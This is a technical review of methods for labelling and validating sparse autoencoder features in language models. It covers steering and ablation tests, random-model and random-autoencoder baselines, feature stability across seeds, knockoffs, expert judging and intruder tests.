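The pigeon feature may have affected the model's output even though the model never names a pigeon. At strength 10, the model describes a robin that weighs 465 grams and has a record speed of 140 miles per hour. Ronge and colleagues call the descriptions correct, but a real American robin weighs about 80 grams. The weight and speed would suit a racing pigeon better, and the feature does fire on "Racing Pigeon". The change from hummingbird to robin, however, may have little to do with the feature. If "robin" was already a close second,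 any small disturbance would have caused the change.

Their appendix has an example of how easily that happens. Without steering, the model's ideal breakfast included a cup of coffee. Subtracting the feature labelled as coffee's cultural significance removed the coffee at −1, but it was back at −2 and gone again at −5. Even the unsteered text after "My favorite drink is" differs between two of their tables. In one, the model continues with recipes for mojitos, and in the other with memories of drinking them.

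One successful prompt is enough to show that a feature can have an effect, such as the coffee feature changing a margarita to coffee in the model's output, but not how often the effect occurs. One success in one trial is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 100%. With 15 successes on 20 varied prompts, the range would be 51% to 91%.

A successful steering test doesn't confirm the label either. At strength 2, three different coffee features in layer 18 each made the model choose coffee and say that it usually drinks it black but sometimes adds milk or cream, so the prompt couldn't separate them. The layer 29 feature that responds to the letters "coff" also produced fluent text about coffee at strengths 10, 20 and 30. Suppressing this same feature had turned "coffin" into "casket", so a feature with the wrong label had passed the obvious steering test.

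### Do better labels mean better steering?

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests steering on many features and instructions. A judge model gives each steered answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings gives a score of 0. Steering with autoencoder features did worse than simple baselines. Asking the model in the prompt to bring in the concept worked far better.

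Wang and colleagues then tested whether autoencoders with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders for three models, and compared each one's average detection accuracy with its average steering score on 100 labelled features. The association was weak, with a Kendall's τb of 0.298 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Leaving ties aside, the autoencoder with better labels was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The association was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token, and there was no reliable association in those with 160 or more.

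Wang and colleagues also picked out the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering with these features worked much better. Scores rose from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, though the maximum is 2. The association with label quality fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. This goes further than the evidence, because the label score still described each whole autoencoder, not the selected features. All 90 data points are averages, so they can't show whether a well-labelled feature is a better choice than a badly labelled one from the same autoencoder.

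A more basic problem with both studies is that a low score can mean either that the feature is useless for steering or that its label is wrong. The judge checks the output for the concept in the label, so a feature labelled "coffee" that reliably makes the model write about tea gets a concept rating of 0, just like a feature that does nothing.

Jørgensen and Hansen took this into account in their May 2026 reply to AxBench. They labeled features with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature got a tag as its label if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check of the feature's effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately.

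On several of the sites, these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They were still behind prompting, so the paper's subtitle, that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", somewhat overstates the result. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed.

This suggests that bad labels were part of the reason for the AxBench result. They can't have been the whole reason, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Choosing the features helped, and the simpler labels may have helped too, since prompting also improved with them. We also can't infer much about the typical feature from fifty good matches per site, chosen from an autoencoder with 131,000 features.

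When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the check on output effects, performance fell only modestly. So a feature that closely follows a topic in human-tagged text usually pushes the model towards that topic, and evidence from firing is more useful than the weak association across 90 autoencoders might suggest. Their way of counting errors may explain the difference. Their matching score is calculated as if every topic appeared in one post in a thousand, so for a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as in an ordinary F1 score. A balanced detection test penalises overly broad labels far less.

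### Labels from outputs and weights

A more direct solution is to write the label from the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) did this by giving the explainer the tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes, along with other evidence. Steered text can serve the same purpose, even when it is nonsense. Ronge and colleagues pushed all five coffee features in layer 18 to strengths at which the model could no longer write sentences, and the debris is revealing:

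| Feature | Existing label, shortened | Words that strong steering brings out | A possible output label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7546 | Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | wine, sparkling, celebrate, toast | Drinks for a celebration |
| 9463 | Coffee and related terms | beans, grounds, grinder, shop, break | Words that follow "coffee" |
| 15276 | Coffee-related experiences | brew, brewing, cup, filter | Brewing coffee |
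| 17350 | Cafés and coffee culture | café, laptop, Wi-Fi, ordering | Spending time in a café |
| 28590 | Coffee's cultural significance | tea, estate, orthodox, leaf, grade | Types and grades of tea |

The last column is guesswork from one prompt, but it separates the features much better than their labels do. The café label fits its feature's output well. The output of feature 28590 seems to be more about tea than coffee. It included "orthodox", which is a way of processing tea leaves, and "auction". Feature 9463 may help the model complete phrases such as "coffee beans" and "coffee break", which makes sense for a feature that fires on the word "coffee".

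In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a feature's decoder direction with the vocabulary to find the tokens it promotes, and its encoder direction with the input token vectors to find those it responds to. This method uses neither text nor an explainer. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in both spelling and the model's own representation, and if a few of them stand out clearly from the rest.

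In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly recognize tokens and late ones mostly promote them. Few features in the early layers pass the test on the output side, but more than half do in the last. On the input side, the share is high at first and negligible after the first third of the layers. This fits the late "coff" feature. It also means that an output label for an early Llama feature will often be empty. (The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection, although the pattern across layers changed little when they moved them.)

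To check the method, they ablated 100 semantic features in each of several layers and measured the effect on the token that each feature should promote most. As a control, they ablated another feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of matching length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. In the last layers this result is close to guaranteed, since the model does little computation between the feature and the output. Each test used the prompt on which the feature fires most strongly, so effects on ordinary text are probably smaller.

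Some features have a clear function that no explainer could infer from a list of tokens or passages. Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on at each point. Removing one of these features typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing its matched control. The best label for such a feature might be "makes later tokens attend here".

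### When the effect depends on the prompt

A label that describes a feature's effect is accurate only if that effect is much the same each time. Hoang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on three autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. They ablated a feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed. Then they compared these changes in pairs by cosine similarity.

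If a feature supports the word "coffee" wherever it fires, ablating it lowers the score of "coffee" every time, so the average similarity between the changes in output is close to 1. Ablating a "say a capital" feature lowers the score of "Austin" in one prompt and "Paris" in another. The similarity is 0.5 if each change is made up equally of a part shared by all capitals and a part specific to one, and 0 if the changes have nothing in common.

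Hoang and colleagues first examined features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects that lined up in a single direction. About another 19% had effects that varied in a small number of directions, and the rest had mostly scattered effects or no pattern the method could classify. For example, a feature for France might affect the names of other countries in one sentence and names of languages in another.

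They also looked at features that fire reliably while the model copies a word or applies a rule from the prompt. Only 3 of the 239 had a single direction, but some of these features clearly matter. In one task, the model had to find the trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. Ablating nine features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine others that were about as active left it at 94% on average.

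A feature with scattered effects can therefore still have a meaning. For example, "say a capital" can accurately describe what a feature does even though the capital changes with the context. But scattered effects are a problem for steering with a fixed direction, and for labels that just list promoted tokens. The study covers only one layer of one small model. Its comparison also includes every token in the vocabulary, so many small, irrelevant changes could hide a consistent effect on the few tokens that matter.

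### Controls

Most of the doubts about the steering cases come down to missing comparisons. The simplest control is a random direction of the same length as the steering vector. If it also turns the hummingbird into a robin, the pigeon feature deserves no credit. A random direction is easy to beat, though, because the model may hardly react to it. A feature on a similar theme is a harder test. Here is what 50 continuations on varied prompts might look like, with invented numbers:

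| Direction added | Mention coffee | Mention tea | Read fluently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 50 |
| Random, same length | 5 | 4 | 48 |
| Tea feature | 14 | 38 | 47 |
| Coffee feature | 41 | 9 | 46 |

The coffee feature produces 36 more mentions of coffee than the random direction and 27 more than the tea feature. The second difference is the better estimate of the effect that is specific to coffee. If the tea feature had produced 39 mentions of coffee, the accurate label for the coffee feature's effect would be "hot drinks".

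For ablation, the control has to be another feature that fires about as strongly at the same position, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

Several strengths are necessary because features differ in how strongly they must be steered before the output visibly changes. In the Llama study, one coffee feature worked at a strength of 2, while the "coff" feature had no visible effect until 10. Testing both only at 5 would have made the first look effective and the second inert. It's also best to fix the prompts and the measure of success beforehand, since 20 prompts at six strengths will nearly always produce at least one impressive example. Turning down deception-labelled features failed to stop lies, and this result carries more weight than the tennis case partly because the researchers tried over a hundred features.

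The last column of the table is there because an effect can be large and specific without being the intended one. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino ablated 200 features in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to try to make it better at recognizing which questions it couldn't answer. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than for random sets of 200 features, which would normally count as a clear success. But the ablation had made the model invent things. On questions it should have been able to answer, a judge found that wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

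### Strong steering and natural strength

Even a well-controlled steering experiment can be criticized for putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Most features fire on fewer than one token in a thousand, but Jørgensen and Hansen clamp theirs to a high value on every token, including the start-of-text marker. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. How a model behaves when a coffee feature is active on every token may have little to do with how it normally handles coffee.

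Ablating a feature and steering with it can give very different results. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a very small toy model that stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions on one line. If one such pair is "hot" and "cold", a feature that fires on "hot" stays silent on "cold" because activations can't be negative, so ablating it on cold texts does nothing. But subtracting its direction produces "cold" very effectively. In five such pairs, the ablation effect was exactly zero although steering was strong and specific. Bal also tested GPT-2, where one of the seven features that matched a concept had no effect when ablated. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy models.

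Ablation at natural strength avoids most of this objection because it removes only what the feature was contributing, and only where the feature fired. It can still put the model in an odd state, such as processing a paragraph about espresso with one of the usual coffee features missing.

The weakness of ablating a single feature is that similar features may make up for the missing one. Ablating all five coffee features in a layer together would help show whether they do, as long as the control ablates an equally large and active group of features.

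When steering and ablation give different results, the label should reflect the difference. If adding a feature makes the model write about coffee, but ablating the feature and its neighbours on texts about coffee changes nothing, the label should be "can make the model write about coffee" rather than "the model's coffee feature". If ablation makes the output worse but steering has no effect, the feature may supply information that other parts of the model need, as a "Dallas" feature does when the model has to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. These differences are easier to interpret when the steering strength stays within the feature's recorded range and steering is applied only at tokens where the feature might plausibly fire.

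## Checking the scores against random models, retrained autoencoders and human judges

A label can score well even if the model never learned the pattern it describes. Many regularities in text remain in a model's activity whether or not the model uses them. The autoencoder also adds a bias, because its training rewards any way of dividing up that activity that needs few active features. To find out how much of a score is due to the model, researchers have computed the same scores for random models and random autoencoders, retrained autoencoders from new starting points, and asked people to judge features.

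Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical structure in a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as independent. An autoencoder could find features for stretches of that curve, and they might get sensible labels, even though nothing in the model depends on the curve. Tiling can also produce features the model doesn't use, as when an autoencoder divides a curve into 500 segments but the model works with 100 directions, so that most of the 500 features match nothing the model uses.

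One reader replied that a description in human terms can be useful even if the model uses different categories. For example, features for red squares and red circles still show that the model represents colour and shape. This is a fair point about finding out what information is present, but it doesn't help identify which unit the model relies on, since the raw activity contains the same information. Another reader suggested controls, such as repeating the analysis on a model with random weights.

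### Labels for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
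|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomized except for token vectors | All weights apart from the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Fully randomized | All weights, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | The trained weights stay, but a token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

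Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and tested them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained one.

The noise control helps to explain this result. In a random network, "coffee" still enters as the same vector every time, and the random weights turn that vector into similar activity. An autoencoder can give this activity its own feature, which the explainer will correctly label "the word coffee". The noise control gives every occurrence a new vector, so the autoencoder has no consistent activity from which to learn such a feature.

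Heap and colleagues make the same point with a calculation. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of activations, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are nonzero, and only their directions have changed. Real networks do more than one multiplication, but in toy experiments a small random network with a ReLU step also kept this structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

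These labels are therefore accurate, because a feature that fires on one word does follow that word in both trained and random models, and the score measures this correctly. But a high score is not evidence of something the model learned. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that autoencoders miss meaningful features in trained models.

They did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens, using entropy. If a share pᵢ of the activation falls on token i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, but in random models it generally stayed lower, which suggests that the random models' features were mostly simple token features. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, though, because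 a feature that fires on an arbitrary mixture of tokens also scores high. The features in the noise control did so.

The coffee feature at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on coffee terms in German and Japanese, which is better evidence than its label score that it reflects something the model learned. There is no reason to expect a fully randomized model to produce similar activity for "coffee" and "Kaffee", although one that kept the trained token vectors might, since related words can have similar vectors. But a random model could easily contain a feature like the one that follows the letters "coff".

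### Autoencoders with random parts

The other random control keeps the trained model and limits what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
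- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the directions that determine when features fire stay random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active per token. For labels, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each kind from their top-activating examples and then took a balanced detection test. The headline result is a score of 0.87 for the best restricted autoencoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Results for one common design on the other tests were:

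| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how accurately the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts, where chance accuracy is 0.5. The editing test swaps activations between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

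Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. This seems right, but their baselines are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen decoder direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large, so the decoder has plenty of room to learn. Even under the strictest limit they tried, 0.95, the learned component can reach 0.31.

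The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for labels, because labels describe when a feature fires, and both decoder baselines still let training change that. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for features whose firing directions were never trained, so a detection score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a feature was learned. Part of the reason may be that, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, the sentences furthest along a random direction also tend to have something in common.

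"Match" is also too strong a word for some of the other results. With three training runs per condition, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing test looks doubtful in one case. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. If a useless autoencoder can score 0.485, the editing test has almost no room to show improvement.

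The same paper also reports a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. Matryoshka autoencoders were among the three, and they came last when Korznikov and colleagues tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench. In the benchmark's own study, Matryoshka autoencoders had been the best at recovering directions, so that advantage evidently depends on the training settings.

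*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that random models and random autoencoder parts test different sources of apparent interpretability. A feature could beat one baseline and not the other. For both baselines, the useful comparison is with the whole range of scores. A score that only one in 100 random features reaches is much better evidence than one that 30 in 100 reach, which supports very little.

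### What survives retraining

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. If a feature comes from the model, it should reappear in another autoencoder trained with a different seed.

EleutherAI compared two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds and found that only about 53% of their features were shared. The autoencoders had 32,768 features each and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same texts in the same order. EleutherAI paired their features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding a third autoencoder reduced the share of features without any counterpart from 47% to 35%. Larger autoencoders had less overlap. Features that fired often were more likely to reappear, but some frequent ones did not, and many features found with only one seed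 had high label scores.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, that differed only in their starting values. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and slightly under a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

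Their labels differed too:

| | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the average feature fires | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Labels containing "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Labels containing "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

The last two rows count only labels with a detection score above 0.7. Stable features scored higher on detection, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable. A label about a string of letters is therefore a reason to suspect the feature depends on the seed, though plenty of stable features have such labels too.

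Unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction. Removing them changed it only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for these features' lower frequency by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

Unstable features may still describe something real, because different autoencoders can divide the same region in different ways. For example, one autoencoder might cover a plane in the model's activity with three features that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can rebuild any point on the plane from positive activations, but the closest match between the sets has a cosine of only 0.5, so none of the features counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule.

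The decoder directions of GPT-2's unstable features fit this explanation. The space they spanned in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. In artificial data, features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others nearly always did. The GPT-2 space was much larger than a plane, however, with an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of an average vector's squared length, so some of the overlap is expected by chance.

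About 8% of the features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more than the length of training. Under 1% of features were unstable in the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, but it reconstructed the activity less well.

Stability provides information that is missing from label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although detection scores could remain high.

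The phrase "the model's coffee feature" is therefore risky, because it suggests that the model contains one such unit and that the autoencoder found it. An autoencoder trained from another seed might have one feature for coffee drinks and one for beans, or a feature for cafés that covers part of each. Tests on a single feature can support the claim that "feature 9463 in this autoencoder fires on coffee terms". The claim that the model has a distinct direction for coffee requires evidence that the direction reappears in other autoencoders. Finding it in two out of two is not enough, since a feature that reappears only 16% of the time would appear in both about once in 40 cases. By the same standard, ten out of ten would put the rate at 69% or more.

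A feature's label can be wrong even if the feature reappears in every retrained autoencoder. Absorption results from the training objective, so a feature for words starting with S might appear in every run and still fail to fire on "short".

### Features that fit a task by luck

The more features someone tests against a task, the more will match it by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but contain no extra information about the task. A classifier receives both the features and their copies, and a feature counts as a discovery if it is more useful to the classifier than its copy by a wide enough margin. The number of copies that are more useful than their originals by the same margin estimates how many discoveries are due to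 luck.

Of 512 highly active features in Pythia 70M, 129 passed the test for sentiment in film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. The guarantee is weakened because the copies follow a bell curve, while a sparse feature is usually exactly zero. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise, but a feature can fail the test and still be related to sentiment. Passing doesn't establish a label either, since a feature for the word "masterpiece" and one for praise in general could both pass.

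### Three experts and 16,384 features

The scores so far all depend on a language model as judge. Kim and colleagues instead asked their three experts to assess all 16,384 features of the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder. Using the example passages and the three models' labels, each expert sorted features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | None |
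| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily, as with "state" and other words in "sta" | Autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a pattern in the form of the words | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, field or tone | Explainer |

Each expert spent about two hours on the task. They judged 45 to 51% of the features well explained and classified another 43 to 46% as having noisy activation. They blamed the explainer for failures on only 5 to 9%. On these figures, better explainer prompts would fix few of the failures, and retraining the autoencoder would be more useful.

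The experts couldn't read all 16,384 features in two hours, so they gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements sorted the rest. The category "noisy activation" can also include features that aren't noisy, because an expert who sees no pattern in 20 short passages can't tell a meaningless feature from one that depends on a whole page or has a clear effect only on the output. EleutherAI's feature that fires on assorted function words and promotes "her" and "she" would probably be put in this category. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that output features may need a category of their own.

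They checked the results against a reference set of 233 features and reported macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with every category weighted equally. Suppose 90 of 100 features are well explained and 10 belong under missed syntax. A judge who calls all 100 well explained is right 90% of the time, but the F1 scores are 0.95 for well explained and 0 for missed syntax, so macro-F1 is only 0.47. The equal weighting matters here because the reference set has just 16 features under missed syntax and 11 under missed context.

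| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds on scores, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert's full results | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Features that one expert judged by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Features that the classifier sorted for one expert | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert therefore seems barely better than the automatic scores, but the experts and the scores made opposite mistakes. The thresholds correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and labeled most of the noisy ones well explained. The experts correctly identified 67 to 87% of the noisy features but only 55 to 75% of the well-explained ones. The experts' mistakes are less harmful for someone who wants to discard bad features before an audit. The small differences in macro-F1 mean little, since one more correct answer in the smallest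 category can raise the average by nearly 0.02.

The rise from about 0.4 to 0.62 came mainly from covering more of the reference set by hand. Every feature in that set had been judged by at least one expert, so combining the three experts' judgements left none for the classifier to sort. Kim and colleagues attribute a net gain of 158 correct labels to this wider coverage and only 9 to majority voting. One expert's hand judgements did about as well as all three combined, so the rise is a weak argument for asking three people. The 233 features are also just 1.4% of the total, and even three experts would have to rely on the classifier for the rest. The classifier may do better on typical features than on the reference set, where difficult ones are overrepresented.

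The reference set has weaknesses too. One of the researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, each categorized the features, and the researcher then read the model's reasons before making the final decision. The researcher took about eight hours and didn't see the experts' answers. But a score of 0.62 measures agreement with one person's reading of the categories, based on the same passages and labels that the experts saw. Nobody wrote new texts to see whether the features fired on them, though one of the experts asked for that option.

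The sessions also showed how labels can influence a judge. One expert usually read the labels first. For feature 10361, this expert saw the word "missing", looked for it in the examples, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a later look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way, while the two experts who had started with the examples showed no such effect. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the first piece of information has too much influence on a judgement. One person and three features are weak evidence, but a judge can easily read the examples first and write down a guess before looking at the label.

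### Testing features without labels

When a label fails a test, the fault may lie with the feature, the explainer or the judge. Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the explainer in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They count a feature as interpretable if people can distinguish passages on which it fires from other passages, even if nobody can put the pattern into words.

In the main test, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens with some tokens marked. The feature fires in four of the passages, and the judge must find the fifth, the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of the activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%.

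Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the human judges did, with a correlation of 0.83. The judges were the researchers, who saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features, so their score for any one feature is rough. Ordinary detection scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human results, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing. The format may explain part of this gap, since fuzzing and the intruder test both mark tokens and detection doesn't.

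A variation of the test shows how much a feature's examples change with activation strength. The feature fired on all five passages, but one came from a different tenth of its activations. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. If most features were simple on-off detectors for one concept, it should have done no better than chance, about 20%.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that takes less compute, using a small embedding model instead of a large judge model. It converts passages to vectors and checks whether the passages on which the feature fires lie close together. This method agreed with the human results about as well as fuzzing did, but only after they trained the embedding model for the task.

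The intruder test can't replace a label, because it doesn't identify the pattern. The "coff" feature would probably pass easily, since a judge would see the same marked letters in four passages. The intruders are passages on which other features fire, chosen without regard to theme, so the test doesn't show whether a coffee feature also responds to tea. The test needs a random baseline as much as a label score does. Its best use is to decide whether a feature is worth labelling. If people can't find the intruder, a better explainer is unlikely to help. If a feature passes but has a low label score, it probably needs a better label.

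### What each control rules out and what it costs

| Control | What a good result makes unlikely | What remains possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | The pattern is present without any learning | The model learned the pattern but doesn't use this feature | Another autoencoder, and labels for about 100 of its features |
| Random autoencoder parts | Almost any large set of features would score as well | The pattern belongs to the text and not the model | About 12 hours on one high-end processor for each of three baselines |
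| Retraining | The feature is an accident of one starting point | Every run makes the same mistake, such as absorption | A full training run per seed |
| Knockoffs | The link with a task is luck | The feature follows something that only accompanies the task | A few thousand texts with known answers |
| Expert judges | The label misses an obvious pattern in the examples | The feature behaves differently on other texts | About 2.70 dollars per feature |
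| Intruder test | The examples have nothing visible in common | The pattern isn't the one in the label | 50 to 100 questions to a judge model per feature |

The figure for experts assumes that Kim and colleagues paid for the full three-hour sessions at their rate of 70 dollars an hour, or 630 dollars for 233 features. At that price, a million features would cost 2.7 million dollars, compared with about 200 dollars for automatic labels. Human judgement is affordable for the few features a claim depends on, and for a random sample to check how far the rest can be trusted.

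Most users of a public autoencoder can't retrain it, but another group may have published one for the same model and layer. Comparing a feature's decoder direction with every decoder direction in that autoencoder takes less than a second. A close match is fairly good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on one training run. The lack of a match could be due to the random seed or to differences in size, design or training text.
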